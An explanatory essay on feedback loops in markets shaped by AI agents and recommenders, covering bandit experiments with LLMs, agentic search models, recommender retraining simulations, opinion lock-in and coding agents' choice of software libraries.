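Some wrong commitments are unavoidable in a test this short. An agent that gave each peer 25 questions and compared the results would still favour the worse one about one time in four. An agent that sticks with the worse peer also gets only about five fewer correct answers per run. The agents' early commitment is stronger evidence, because after a few rounds they could not have known which peer was better.

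Asking the agents to explore did not solve the problem. In a larger experiment, Choi and colleagues put GPT-5 and three small open models in a group to work on hard science questions. Each agent repeatedly picked a peer to consult, with instructions to balance exploration with using what it knew. GPT-5 consulted Qwen2.5-7B in 294 of 297 interactions, so it learned almost nothing about the other two. In another test, ten agents each held one passage of text, and the agents with useful passages changed from question to question. Agents with the same instructions did worse than agents that picked peers at random, because they often stayed with a single peer.

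Models also settle on one option when both are equally good. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, asked DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 to look for gold by choosing between two planets, X and Y. In one condition, both planets yielded gold 25 per cent of the time. In the other, X yielded gold 75 per cent of the time and Y 25 per cent. Each model played 200 games of 100 rounds in each condition. The table gives results at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness in the model's answers.

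| Model | Equal planets: games with at least 80% of choices on one planet | Unequal planets: choices of the better one | Unequal planets: switches after a round without gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 97% | 95% | 2% |
| Gemini-2.5 | 95% | 98% | 1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 96% | 10% |

People who played an equal-odds game in an earlier study split their choices about evenly. Sticking with one planet did not reduce the models' earnings when the planets were equal, and in the unequal game they earned nearly as much as possible. But the models almost always tried X first, and X was the better planet in the unequal game. Wang and colleagues did not report a version with the better planet in second place, so we don't know how often a model would have stayed on the worse one. They also limited each answer to a single character, which left the models no room to reason.

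Raising the temperature made the choices more random without making exploration more useful. At the highest setting, Gemini-2.5 picked the better planet only 65 per cent of the time, and its earnings fell from 74 to 50 out of a possible 75 or so. Useful exploration favours options with few trials and tapers off as evidence builds up, which random answers don't do.

Training can improve a model's average result while making it more likely to give up on the best option. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained two small Qwen models on bandit problems with five options. Some learned from worked examples of UCB, and others by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good choices. The trained models did about as well as UCB on average, including in games six times longer than those in training. But they were also more likely than the untrained models to stop exploring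 early and do badly for the rest of the game. Some models rewarded for copying UCB earned more than UCB by dropping options sooner after a few poor results.

An agent's average loss can hide the rare games in which it settles on the worse option. Suppose a careful agent loses 5 successes to exploration in every game. A greedier agent loses 2 in nineteen games out of twenty, but 40 in the twentieth, when it abandons the best option. Its average loss is 3.9, so it looks better. If the games were longer, the careful agent's loss would grow slowly, while the greedier agent's loss in the twentieth game would keep growing at a constant rate. In a choice loop, the greedier agent would also leave the next agent a short, poor record of the option it abandoned.

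Chen and colleagues tested small models, and the newest model in the tests of planets and arithmetic peers was GPT-5, so stronger models released in 2026 may explore better. The incentive problem would remain, because even a perfect reasoner making a single purchase has no reason to explore for the benefit of strangers.

### When agents can check before they buy

In the bandit model, an agent learns about an option only by choosing it. A shopping agent can also ask questions first, and if it shares the answers, they become evidence for later shoppers. Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues (2026) modelled such a market in *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets*, using the example of a customer looking for a caterer. She can check some things before hiring, such as whether the caterer is free on the date and can cater for a guest's diet, but she learns others, such as how the food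 tastes, only at the event.

Customers arrive one at a time. Each sees the results of earlier inspections and purchases and gives every caterer a score. In the simplest version, where one inspection covers all the checks, the score is

V × Q − P − c/π.

V is what a successful event is worth to her, Q is the estimated chance that a caterer who passes inspection will do a good job, and P is the price. An inspection costs c and succeeds with estimated probability π, so c/π is the average amount spent on inspections for each pass. Lucier and colleagues proved that her best plan is to inspect caterers in order of score, hire the first who passes, and ignore any whose score is zero or less.

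In the long run, for every caterer, either customers keep inspecting it and the market's estimates converge on the truth, or its score falls to zero or below for even the keenest customer and nobody inspects it again. The first kind of caterer is "learned", and Lucier and colleagues call the second kind "lost".

Unlike the greedy choosers between two databases, these customers never abandon a caterer just because another looks better. Even the top caterer is sometimes booked, so some customers always move down the list, and any caterer with a positive score keeps getting inspections. Each caterer's chance of being dropped depends only on its own record. In this model, a run of bad luck at the start can therefore shut out a caterer, but an incumbent's popularity can't.

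Lower inspection costs make such losses less likely. Suppose V is 1, Q is 1/2 and the price is zero. When an inspection costs 0.2, a caterer is worth inspecting only if its estimated chance of passing is above 40 per cent. When an inspection costs 0.05, the threshold is 10 per cent, so customers give up on a caterer only after a much worse start. Lucier and colleagues proved that lowering the cost of the same inspection never shrinks the set of learned firms or reduces customers' long-run benefit.

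In simulated markets of 15 firms and 5,000 customers, nearly all the firms survived when inspections were cheapest, but most did not when inspections were most expensive. At every inspection cost, most of the firms that did not survive were ones that customers would have kept inspecting had they known the truth.

### When better questions make the market learn less

AI agents can also ask more questions before buying, but the effect of this is less certain. Lucier and colleagues proved that asking more questions for the same cost helps in the long run if later customers see the result of each check. It can do harm if they see only whether the caterer passed the whole inspection.

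The proof uses a single firm, which could be our caterer. An inspection costs 0.2, the price is zero, and a successful event is worth 1. The caterer is free on 99 per cent of dates, but customers initially think 99 per cent and 1 per cent equally likely. Everyone knows that it can meet the dietary needs at two thirds of events, and that when it can, the food is good three times out of four.

At first, customers can check only whether a caterer is free on the date, and they find out about the diet at the event. A caterer that is free on 99 per cent of dates almost never fails this check, so a failure is strong evidence that a caterer is usually booked. Customers give up on such a caterer only if its failures ever outnumber its passes, which happens one time in 99.

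Now customers' AI agents ask about the date and the diet in the same conversation, and the platform records one result for both. The caterer fails 34 per cent of its first inspections, nearly always because of the diet, but later customers cannot see the reason. They know that a caterer who was rarely free would fail more than 99 per cent of the time, so one failure cuts the probability that this caterer is usually free from 50 to about 26 per cent. Its estimated chance of passing falls to 17 per cent, below the 27 per cent needed to justify the cost of another inspection, so nobody inspects the caterer again.

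| What the agent checks | What later customers see | Chance that the market loses this good caterer |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Pass or fail | 1% |
| Date and diet | One result for both | 34% |
| Date and diet | A separate result for each | 1% |

If the platform reported the two results separately, customers would learn nothing new from a failure on diet, because they already know that share, and the chance of losing the caterer would go back to one in 99. With the combined result, the average long-run benefit per customer falls from about 0.29 to 0.19. This loss comes from how the platform records the agents' findings, since the agents themselves learn more about each caterer than before. Under the model's assumptions, the platform could fix this by publishing counts of passes and failures for each check, without publishing whole conversations.

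In the simulations, when agents made all five checks before buying, an average of 13.3 of the 15 firms survived if customers saw each result, and 6.7 if they saw only a pooled result. A typical firm passed all five checks only about 13 per cent of the time, so its pooled record was mostly unexplained failures. The estimated benefit to customers was 0.92 with separate results and 0.76 with pooled ones. Even with pooled results, the benefit rose as agents made more checks, because avoiding more bad purchases outweighed the loss of firms. Lucier and colleagues then varied the market in five ways. With pooled results, making all the checks always left fewer firms than making only some, and it did not always increase the benefit to customers.

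Better search can also hurt customers by raising prices, even if the platform reports every result and the market loses no firms. When inspections are more demanding, fewer caterers suit any one customer, so those who do have fewer rivals and can charge more. Cheaper inspections do not have this effect in the model, at least when the surviving firms are all alike.

The model assumes that customers report truthfully, that firms don't improve or decline, and that everyone reasons by Bayes' rule. The last assumption is doubtful for AI agents. Customers in the model keep inspecting a caterer with a mixed record as long as its score is positive. An agent that settles on one supplier as quickly as GPT-5 settled on a peer would leave the others with shorter records, and more of the good ones could be lost.

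## What happens when a recommender is retrained on choices it shaped?

Demand tends to concentrate on the items the recommender already favoured, though how much depends on the algorithm and on how closely users follow it. A recommender is a program that predicts what each user will choose and shows the items it rates most likely. Companies retrain it on a log of past choices, and users mostly choose from what they see, so an item that few people saw looks unpopular in the log.

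### One retraining cycle

Suppose a shop's website can show each visitor twenty of its several thousand products. The recommender scores every product for that visitor, and the page shows the twenty with the highest scores. The visitor, or an AI agent shopping for her, buys one, and the shop logs the purchase.

At the end of the month, the shop trains a new model on the log. The log lists purchases but not refusals, so the training method needs another source of negative examples. Bayesian Personalized Ranking (BPR), a common method, compares products a user bought with products she didn't buy, and adjusts the scores to rank the bought ones higher. It treats a product she saw and rejected the same as one she never saw. Researchers call this distortion exposure bias.

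The new model then ranks the products for the next month's visitors, and the cycle repeats. This retraining loop is like the one that may favour PostgreSQL, but each cycle takes a month instead of a year or so, and one company runs every step.

### Two equally good products

Suppose the shop sells products A and B, and one in ten people who see either product buys it. In the first month, the shop arbitrarily shows A to 600 visitors and B to 400. It sells 60 units of A and 40 of B.

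The outcome depends on how exposure responds to sales. If the shop shows each product in proportion to last month's sales, the accidental 60 to 40 split persists indefinitely. If it shows each product in proportion to the square of those sales, a small lead in sales becomes a larger lead in exposure.

| Month | A's exposure, proportional to sales | A's exposure, squared sales, last month's log | A's exposure, squared sales, whole log |
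|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 69% | 69% |
| 3 | 60% | 84% | 77% |
| 4 | 60% | 96% | 83% |
| 5 | 60% | over 99% | 87% |

The drift therefore requires a more than proportional response. This is a reasonable assumption for a page that shows only 20 products, since a product ranked 21st for everyone gets no exposure. Personalisation makes the assumption weaker, because a product ranked 21st for one visitor may be third for another.

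The same rule can lock in a worse product. Suppose 12 per cent of the people who see B buy it, against 10 per cent for A. If the recommender sets each product's exposure in proportion to the square of its sales in last month's log, A still takes over if it starts with more than 59 per cent of the exposure. When A starts with 60 per cent and B with 40, fewer than one visitor in 200 sees B after seven retrainings.

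The example also assumes that the shop compares total sales. If it recorded who saw each product, it could compare sales per viewer, or adjust each purchase for the probability that the shop had shown the product. But a product that nobody sees has no sales per viewer, so the shop would still need to explore by showing such products to some customers.

### The first simulations

In the 2000s, people disagreed about whether recommenders helped shoppers discover niche products or made popular ones more popular. *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (2009) used a mathematical model and simulations to show that each person may explore more products even as overall sales become more concentrated.

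Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, studied the effect of retraining itself. They simulated 100 users with fixed tastes, so they knew each item's true value to each user. Ten new items appeared at every step, and each user picked one based on its value and its place in the list. For a user to pick the tenth item over the first, it had to be worth about six times as much to them.

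In one version of the simulation, the recommender trained once, halfway through 100 steps, and in the other it trained at every step after the first ten. Chaney and colleagues measured how similar two users had become by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one had chosen. People with similar tastes should choose some of the same things anyway, so the researchers compared the result with that of an ideal recommender that knew everyone's true values.

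After a single training, users became slightly more alike than they would have under ideal recommendations, but the effect faded. With repeated training, every algorithm except random recommendation made users too similar, and the excess grew with each cycle without a matching gain in value to users. The users who got the least value generally overlapped the most with their nearest neighbour. Chaney and colleagues suggest that an algorithm with a simplified picture of taste serves people with unusual preferences badly.

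Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, started with about a million real ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 people. In each of 20 rounds, a simulated version of each person picked one film from a recommended list, a formula generated a rating for it, and the recommender was retrained on the result. The study compared an algorithm that recommends films similar users liked, one that recommends the most popular films, and Bayesian Personalized Ranking (BPR).

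The average popularity of the recommended films rose under all three algorithms, and fastest under BPR. BPR initially recommended a relatively large part of the catalogue, but that part shrank over the rounds. The mix of genres in women's records moved towards the mix in the original data, where men had supplied three quarters of the ratings.

These users never chose anything outside the list, so no independent evidence entered the log after the start. Mansoury and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for the effect, but it assumes that recommended films are more popular than the films in the log, and only the simulation tests that assumption.

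### Two years of simulated shopping

A more realistic simulation has to let people ignore the recommender. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, using the Amazon purchase histories of 2,191 people. They used six months of real data to train the models and simulated the next 24 months day by day. Each day, the same people shopped as in the real data and bought the same number of items, but the simulation determined which items. At the end of each month, they retrained the recommender on the latest four months of data.

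The adoption rate was the chance that a shopper took something from a list of twenty recommendations instead of choosing alone. The researchers tried six rates from 0 to 1 with each of seven algorithms, and ran each combination three times.

They measured diversity with two Gini coefficients. One measures how unevenly a person's purchases are spread over the goods they buy, and the other how unevenly everyone's combined purchases are spread over all goods. As adoption rose, each person's purchases became more evenly spread under every algorithm, while total demand became more concentrated under nearly all of them. The table compares full adoption with no adoption for the two algorithms that differed most.

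| Measure | LightGCN | NeuMF |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality within each person's purchases | 11% lower | 35% lower |
| Diversity of total demand | 28% lower | about the same |
| Overlap between shoppers | 110% higher | 33% lower |

LightGCN, which finds patterns in the network of shoppers and goods, recommended only the twenty most popular goods, and sales of everything else stopped. NeuMF, a neural network that matches shoppers to goods, increased sales across the whole range, though the extra sales of niche goods were mainly to people who had bought them before. NeuMF also predicted purchases best, so accuracy did not require concentrating sales on a few goods here. However, the Amazon customers had presumably seen Amazon's own recommendations, and Chaney and colleagues warn that tests on such data favour algorithms similar to the one that shaped it.

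Each person's purchases can become more varied while purchases overall become more concentrated on a few products. Suppose ten shoppers each have a different favourite product, and each buys the favourite eight times, coffee once and vitamins once. Coffee and vitamins make up 20 per cent of the 100 purchases. A recommender then suggests coffee and vitamins to everyone, and each shopper buys the favourite four times, coffee three times and vitamins three times. Each shopper's purchases are now more evenly spread, but coffee and vitamins make up 60 per cent of the total.

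### Does individual variety last?

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, questioned the half of this result that concerns individuals. They simulated Amazon shopping again, with 1,021 people and 1,448 kinds of goods, and added 366 Last.fm users' listening histories of 9,254 artists. They used eight algorithms and retrained them every month for two years. The training data included everything up to that point during the first year, and the latest twelve months plus the original data after that.

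At the end of the two years, demand on Amazon was again more concentrated when adoption was higher. Under SpectralCF, another network-based algorithm, the Gini coefficient for total demand was 0.71 with no adoption and 0.95 with full adoption. In a sample of goods, raising adoption from 20 to 80 per cent increased purchases of coffee by 36 per cent and reduced sales of everything else. ItemKNN, which recommends goods that often appear in the same histories, helped niche products more.

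Total demand changed less on Last.fm. The most popular artists gained almost no new listeners, and most of their extra plays came from existing listeners.

When the researchers followed each simulation through time instead of comparing end states, they found that each person's consumption became less even over the months at any given adoption rate, with every algorithm and in both datasets. Higher adoption gave people a more varied start but did not stop the decline. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the gain in individual diversity is an illusion created by comparing end states.

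Individual diversity fell in much the same way whatever the adoption rate, so something other than the recommender probably drove much of the decline. One candidate is the rule for how people shop without recommendations, which favours goods they have often bought before. The diversity measure may also contribute, since repeat purchases build up as a purchase history gets longer.

The individual Gini coefficient also doesn't measure how many different products a person buys. Someone who buys two products five times each has a coefficient of 0, which means perfectly even, and so does someone who buys ten products once each. On Last.fm, SpectralCF made individual listening more even without leading people to new artists.

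### What the simulations build in

Both Amazon simulations leave out product quality, so their results show concentration but can't show lock-in. When shoppers chose without the recommender, 40 per cent of the options they considered were the most popular goods overall, 40 per cent were goods they often bought, and 20 per cent were unfamiliar goods picked at random. Popularity therefore affected choices even when nobody followed the recommender.

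A shopper who follows the recommender also always buys one of the twenty suggestions, even if none appeals to her. Real shoppers can leave the page, which would limit how far a poor recommendation spreads. The total number of purchases is fixed, so one product can gain sales only if others lose them. In a real shop, recommendations may lead people to buy more, so a niche product could sell more and still lose share.

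The "products" on Amazon were categories such as coffee and vitamins, so the simulations don't show whether one brand of coffee would displace a better one. The models also leave out prices, brand loyalty and the desire for something new, which further limits how well the results apply to markets.

The size of the effects also depends on the set-up. In the 2025 simulation, full adoption made individual purchases on Amazon 11 to 35 per cent more even. The change was mild in the 2026 simulation, which used a different sample of shoppers, different training windows and a partly different set of algorithms. Neither simulation varied how often the recommender retrained. In the two-product example, the speed of the drift depended heavily on whether the shop used one month's log or the whole log.

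### Randomised trials on real platforms

*How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2019) reports the best test of whether recommenders affect individual and total diversity differently, a field experiment at a large North American retailer. The experiment covered 82,290 products and more than 1.1 million users, and compared shoppers who saw "customers who bought this also bought" recommendations with shoppers who saw none.

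Recommendations reduced the diversity of total sales across a wide range of product categories. Individual shoppers' purchases could become more diverse at the same time, as happened in the 2025 simulation. Recommendations based on purchases reduced sales diversity more than those based on page views, possibly because views also include products that people considered but didn't buy.

The trial supports the claim that following a recommender concentrates demand. It does not isolate the effect of retraining, because it compared having recommendations with having none. To measure the loop, a company would have to retrain one recommender on choices it had influenced and another on choices made without recommendations, then compare the results over many months.

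Holtz's *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* reports a different pattern in a trial on the music service Spotify, where personalised podcast recommendations made each user's listening less diverse but made listening across all users more diverse. The comparison group explains some of the difference, because those users saw podcasts popular among people of similar age and background. Personalisation can spread demand more widely than a popularity list does and still concentrate it more than having no recommendations would.

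In the Spotify trial, personalised recommendations also affected what people streamed in parts of the app that the experiment had not changed. A platform therefore can't measure people's independent taste just by leaving out clicks on recommendations, because some of the remaining clicks come from people its recommendations have already influenced.

### Recommenders built on language models

Language models can enter this loop at several points, and *EchoTrace* (Park, Lee and Lee, 2026) compares three. In one system, GPT-4o looked at two items that nobody had chosen and guessed which one a user would prefer, and the guess went into the training data as if it were a real choice. In another, GPT-4o wrote profiles of users and items for a conventional recommender to learn from. In the third, a language model made the recommendations itself.

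The researchers retrained each system after each of five periods, using data about films, books and local businesses. In the main experiment, users accepted everything the system recommended. Both systems that put GPT-4o's output into the training data recommended more popular items than people had actually chosen, in all three datasets. The system that recommended directly did not, and sometimes favoured popular items slightly less than people did. But 4 to 13 per cent of its recommendations were for things that did not exist, which may have made it look less biased towards popular items than it was.

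GPT-4o's profiles contained many errors. On the film data, it guessed the wrong occupation for 93 per cent of users, and it often called people film critics, an occupation that was not on the list. The error rate stayed about the same over the five periods. Claude Haiku 4.5 and a Qwen model showed similar patterns of bias and invention, so the problem was not specific to one developer's model.

Park and colleagues also looked at attention, which determines how much each item in the user's history influences the next recommendation. For 86 to 92 per cent of users, the item with the most attention was one the system had previously recommended. That share fell to between 45 and 65 per cent when half of the added choices came from real people. In that case, recall (the share of the user's real choices that the system predicted) rose by 24 per cent over the five periods on the film data. It had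 fallen by up to 6 per cent when all the added choices came from the system.

The system may have favoured its own recommendations because they were the newest items in each history, not because it had produced them. *LLM Biases* (Han, Hu and Zhang, 2026) shows that a common way of encoding word order shifts attention towards recent items.

Han and colleagues also explain how attention can amplify popularity. Suppose a history contains 60 mentions of A and 40 of B. If each mention has the same relevance score, A gets 60 per cent of the attention. But attention grows exponentially with the score, and frequent items get more training updates that can raise their scores. If A's score ends up 0.4 higher than B's, each mention of A gets about 1.5 times as much attention as a mention of B. A's share then rises to 69 per cent, the same increase as in the shop that squares its sales.

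The mathematical result applies to one attention component and a simplified form of training. It depends heavily on the assumption that later training does not cancel the advantage that frequent items gain early on. The argument identifies a plausible cause of popularity bias but does not show how large the bias is in a working recommender.

Han and colleagues also studied repeated retraining on a mixture of choices users made themselves and choices they delegated to the previous model. They measured concentration as the probability that two randomly drawn choices are the same, and proved that it rises over successive rounds.

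Retraining can make choices more alike by chance, even if the recommender has no preference for popular items. Each new model learns from a finite sample and picks up its random imbalances, some of which pass to the next model. The expected share of each option does not change. If two options are equally good, each round has 1,000 logged choices, and users delegated 90 per cent of them, the probability that two choices match rises from 0.5 to only about 0.503. With 20 logged choices, it rises to about 0.61. The effect therefore matters mostly for unusual requests, which have few logged choices. The choices users make themselves also limit the effect, so it would become severe only if those nearly disappeared.

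### When users and a language model learn from each other

A language model can also learn from people who have already learned from it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models this as a group of users trying to estimate an unknown number. At each step, every user takes a noisy measurement. The model combines the users' opinions and reports the result, and each user combines that report with their own measurements. Users treat the report as independent evidence, although it contains their own earlier opinions, so they count the same evidence repeatedly.

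Suppose there are 100 users. The model gives each user's opinion a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the model's report a weight of λ₂, where a weight of 1 means it counts as much as one's own evidence. Each time an old opinion passes from the users to the model and back, its weight is multiplied by 100 × λ₁ × λ₂. If both weights are 0.09, this factor is 0.81, so old opinions fade and the group converges on the truth. If both are 0.11, the factor is 1.21. The weight of old opinions then grows exponentially while new measurements arrive at a constant rate, so new measurements never correct early errors.

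Qiu and colleagues proved that lock-in is certain whenever this factor is above 1. They define lock-in as a false belief becoming permanent, which is different from a worse product having a lead. They count a belief as false unless it is exactly right, so a locked-in belief can still be very close to the truth. This may happen if 100 users make unbiased measurements, because their early errors largely cancel. The harm would be greater if the early opinions shared a bias. People may also trust each opinion less when a group is large, which would keep the factor down.

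Unlike people in an information cascade, people here don't take into account that others may have copied, so their confidence keeps growing without new evidence.

The researchers also simulated the process with 100 agents running on GPT-4.1 nano. The agents started with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum and repeatedly consulted an "authority", another copy of the model that summarised what they all believed. On all four topics, they converged near one end of the range of opinion. The simulation is weak evidence about people, because the agents and the authority shared a model, and the agents' instructions specified how far to trust the authority.

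The evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over about a year. Qiu and colleagues measured the diversity of ideas related to morality, politics or religion in users' messages. They predicted that diversity would decline over time, and that the decline would become steeper whenever a new version of the model arrived, because the new version had learned from more recent human data.

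On these subjects, diversity showed the predicted general decline among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The evidence for a change at new releases was stronger. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three releases with data. An analysis of the most active 1 per cent of users, which allowed for differences between individuals, also linked new versions to lower diversity on all six measures, but only two of those results were statistically significant.

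A new version differs from the old one in many ways besides having more recent data. It may answer political questions more cautiously, for example, and users may respond by asking about fewer subjects. The drops would then be real but would not show that the model had learned from its users. Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why the drops happened, and suggest that companies with chatbots could find out by running randomised experiments on their users.

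## Have coding agents entrenched the most popular software?

The evidence so far suggests that coding agents have only partly entrenched the most popular software. They write better code for established tools, and in a few categories they choose the same product nearly every time. In other categories, agents have dropped the incumbent for a newer rival, and recent models increasingly write a feature themselves instead of installing a product.

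A retraining loop is more plausible in software than in any other market, because agents' code often becomes public and AI companies train on public code. For the loop to occur, agents must pick the popular tool when the user doesn't name one, developers must keep it, its use must grow as a result, and the next model must pick it more often. Researchers know much more about which tools agents pick than about the later steps.

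### The cost of an unpopular tool

*The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* measured how much worse agents perform in niche languages. It tested five models in nine languages on 3,011 puzzles from LeetCode, a website that checks programs automatically. DeepSeek-V3, the best of the five, solved 80 per cent at the first attempt in Python, 24 per cent in Erlang and 21 per cent in Racket. Most failures in niche languages were programs that would not compile.

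The penalty does not grow steadily as popularity falls. DeepSeek-V3 solved 77 per cent of the puzzles in Go and 71 per cent in Rust, which ranked seventh and thirteenth in the study's popularity ranking, but only 68 per cent in C, which ranked third. Go and Rust averaged 74 per cent, compared with 76 per cent for the five most popular languages, so nearly all of the penalty for this model fell on Erlang and Racket. Once a language has enough training examples, more popularity may add little. Weaker models seem to need more examples, since Qwen3-Turbo solved only 2 per cent of the puzzles in Rust.

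The researchers also had three coding tools build 17 ordinary applications, such as a cinema booking system, on each of six combinations of frameworks. The experimenter helped only by pasting error messages back into the chat. The tools usually succeeded within three attempts with Django, or with React and Express, but with SolidJS and Actix they often needed more than five attempts or never finished. They also did poorly with a combination that included FastAPI, which had about as many GitHub stars (users' bookmarks) as Django but is much younger, so age may matter as well as popularity.

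The prompts specified the language or framework, so these results show how that choice affects agents' work but give little evidence about which tools agents choose. A developer can still use an unusual tool, but the code will need more corrections. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones may need fewer of these extra corrections.

### What agents pick when nobody names a tool

*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) let models choose libraries and languages themselves. It gave eight models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 525 Python tasks that named no library. It also asked each model 100 times to write the first code for each of several new projects.

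The models used older libraries far more often than newer ones. They used pandas in 58 per cent of computation tasks and never used Polars, a newer library with similar functions whose GitHub stars were growing twice as fast. For a web server, 88 per cent of answers used Flask and 9 per cent used FastAPI. Twist and colleagues also described five projects for which Python is a poor fit, such as a trading platform that needs very fast responses. Python was still the most used language in 23 of 40 combinations of model and project, and no model used Rust.

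The models' coding habits usually outweighed their own recommendations. When the researchers asked which language would be best for each project, the top recommendation matched the language the model then used in only 7 of the 40 cases.

Popularity may not fully explain the models' preference for Python. Twist and colleagues point out that Python did not lead GitHub until 2024, so an even sample of GitHub would have produced a more mixed set of languages. They suspect that AI companies favoured Python when assembling training data or in later training. The evidence that models choose from a narrow range of libraries is also weaker than it looks, because each model used 32 to 39 libraries across all the tasks and the reference solutions used 34.

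Newer models chose differently, favouring the best-known tool in some categories but not in others. Ong and Vikati ran Claude Code with three models on four new projects, using 100 requests that named no tool, and identified a main choice in 2,073 answers. GitHub Actions received 94 per cent of picks for automated testing and release, and Stripe received 91 per cent for payments.

| Job | Established tool | Newer rival |
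|---|---|---|
| Tracking data within a web page | Redux, 0 of 88 picks | Zustand, 57 |
| Testing code | Jest, 7 of 171 | Vitest, 101 |
| Sending email | SendGrid, 7 of 102 | Resend, 64 |
| Connecting a Next.js project to its database | Prisma, 17 of 44 | Drizzle, 27 |

Claude Code knew about the incumbents, since it mentioned Redux in 23 answers without picking it and offered Jest as a second choice 31 times. Its picks also depended on the project. For hosting, it chose Vercel in every JavaScript web project but Railway for most Python deployments, so neither won the whole market.

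The shift towards newer tools may have begun before these models. Among the eight models that Twist and colleagues tested, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet used FastAPI more often than Flask, by 48 per cent to 39.

These results do not establish whether the winning tools are better, and Ong and Vikati warn that they cannot separate a tool's quality from its frequency in the training data. Claude also extracted the picks from its own answers, which could introduce errors. Ong and Vikati's research company, Amplifying, has published the dataset, but it also sells private benchmarks to tool makers, who have more reason to buy them if agents' picks matter. The tables of picks are useful evidence about Claude's behaviour, but the company's claims about market power need separate support.

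### Do developers keep the pick?

Twist and Zhang (2026), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 26,760 pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept or refuse. Five coding agents submitted them to 1,832 public projects. The agents imported at least one library in 29.5 per cent of the requests, but added a dependency, meaning an outside library that the project had not listed before, in only 1.3 per cent.

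Maintainers accepted 57 per cent of the requests that added a dependency, compared with 72.5 per cent of all requests. In Python, where most of the additions occurred, the rates were 65.5 and 76 per cent.

The agents imported 3,988 different outside libraries. This seems to contradict the narrow choices in the earlier experiments, but much of the variety must come from the projects, because an agent editing an existing program mostly uses the libraries already there. The agents' additions were also varied, with 1,119 different libraries among 2,128 new dependencies, but Twist and Zhang attribute much of this variety to a few requests that created whole projects at once.

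So an agent has few opportunities to entrench or displace a tool in an established project. New projects offer many, but these data include few new projects because every project had more than 100 stars on GitHub. Acceptance also doesn't show what the maintainers would have chosen themselves, or whether they kept the library. A stronger test would follow new projects for a year or more and count how many replaced the tools an agent had picked.

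Developers can also steer the choice beforehand. In Ong and Vikati's tests, 357 answers contained no clear pick, and in 57 per cent of those Claude Code had first asked a question or requested permission. It did so most often for jobs where the right tool depends on the project's expected scale.

### Has adoption shifted?

Developers are publishing far more new packages, which are pieces of reusable code that other projects can install. This might seem pointless if agents were steering everyone towards a shrinking set of tools. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) report in *The Customer Is the Builder* that on PyPI, the registry for Python, the monthly number of new packages grew by 26 per cent a year before ChatGPT, by 1 per cent a year from December 2022 to January 2025, and by 23 per cent a year after the first preview of Claude Code in February 2025. On crates.io, the registry for Rust, the figures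 were 39, 19 and 123 per cent.

Coding agents are a likely cause, but the timing only partly fits. When Malo and colleagues tested different months as the turning point, the best fit was August 2024 for PyPI and August 2025 for crates.io. Spam and changes in registry rules may also have contributed.

The counts show that challengers are entering the market, but not whether anyone uses them. Thousands of new packages could appear while every new project installs the same fifty old ones. Total downloads also grew faster on PyPI and npm, the JavaScript registry, after February 2025, but detecting entrenchment would require knowing how those downloads divide between old and new packages.

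Rust has grown even though the models in the 2025 experiments never chose it, so developers can evidently overrule a model's default. In the autumn of 2026 an open-source group published the Craft suite, 12 applications meant to replace products such as Photoshop and Excel. Within 12 days it contained 2.6 million lines of Rust, and at least 61 per cent of the commits (saved changes) credited an AI tool. The group rated the typical application only half ready for real work, so the suite shows that agents can produce a lot of Rust but not how good the code is.

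A challenger can also grow while the incumbent keeps growing. Malo and colleagues tracked installations through Homebrew, a program that installs software on Macs. Bruno, an open-source rival to Postman, a program for testing web services, rose from almost nothing to 75,820 installations a year, 54 per cent of Postman's total. Postman's yearly installations had more than doubled since 2019. AppFlowy, a rival to the note-taking program Notion, reached only 2.4 per cent of Notion's installations. Bruno existed before ChatGPT, and it is unclear from these figures whether agents helped it.

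Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, measured each contributor's success by how many other packages came to depend on their work. They estimated how much of the variation in success came from a lasting personal factor, which could include skill, visibility or an established position. If AI tools favour those already ahead, this share should rise after the tools arrive.

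Among 421 contributors with enough work before and after January 2023, the share rose from 0.29 to 0.38. It also rose by 0.06 in an earlier group that aged without AI tools. After allowing for ageing, Ibrahim and Zaki estimated that the AI era added 0.03, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.22 to +0.23. They detected no break, but a rise of 0.2, about two thirds of the starting figure, would also fit their data.

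The study's dates also limit the result. The main comparison assessed each piece of work 24 months after it began, and the data end in September 2025, so it includes only work begun by September 2023. It therefore tests the first months of ChatGPT much more than it tests coding agents. The comparison also follows contributors instead of packages, so it could miss a change in which packages are popular if contributors stayed successful by leaving fading packages for new ones.

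### React, TypeScript and the convenience loop

People who argue that agents have entrenched popular software often cite React, a library for building web interfaces. Ong attributes agents' use of React to their training data, which contains more projects, answered questions and tutorials for React than for its rivals. Some developers describe a convenience loop, in which people accept React because agents write it fluently, and agents become more fluent with each new React project. People make the same argument about TypeScript, a version of JavaScript in which programmers declare what kind of data each variable holds.

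The trials with React and Express showed that the fluency is real, but the evidence that it drives React's growth is weaker. Agents imported React more often than any other outside library in Twist and Zhang's TypeScript projects, in 1,013 pull requests, but many of those projects presumably used it already. Amplifying's tests can't settle the question either, because both of its web interface projects started with React installed.

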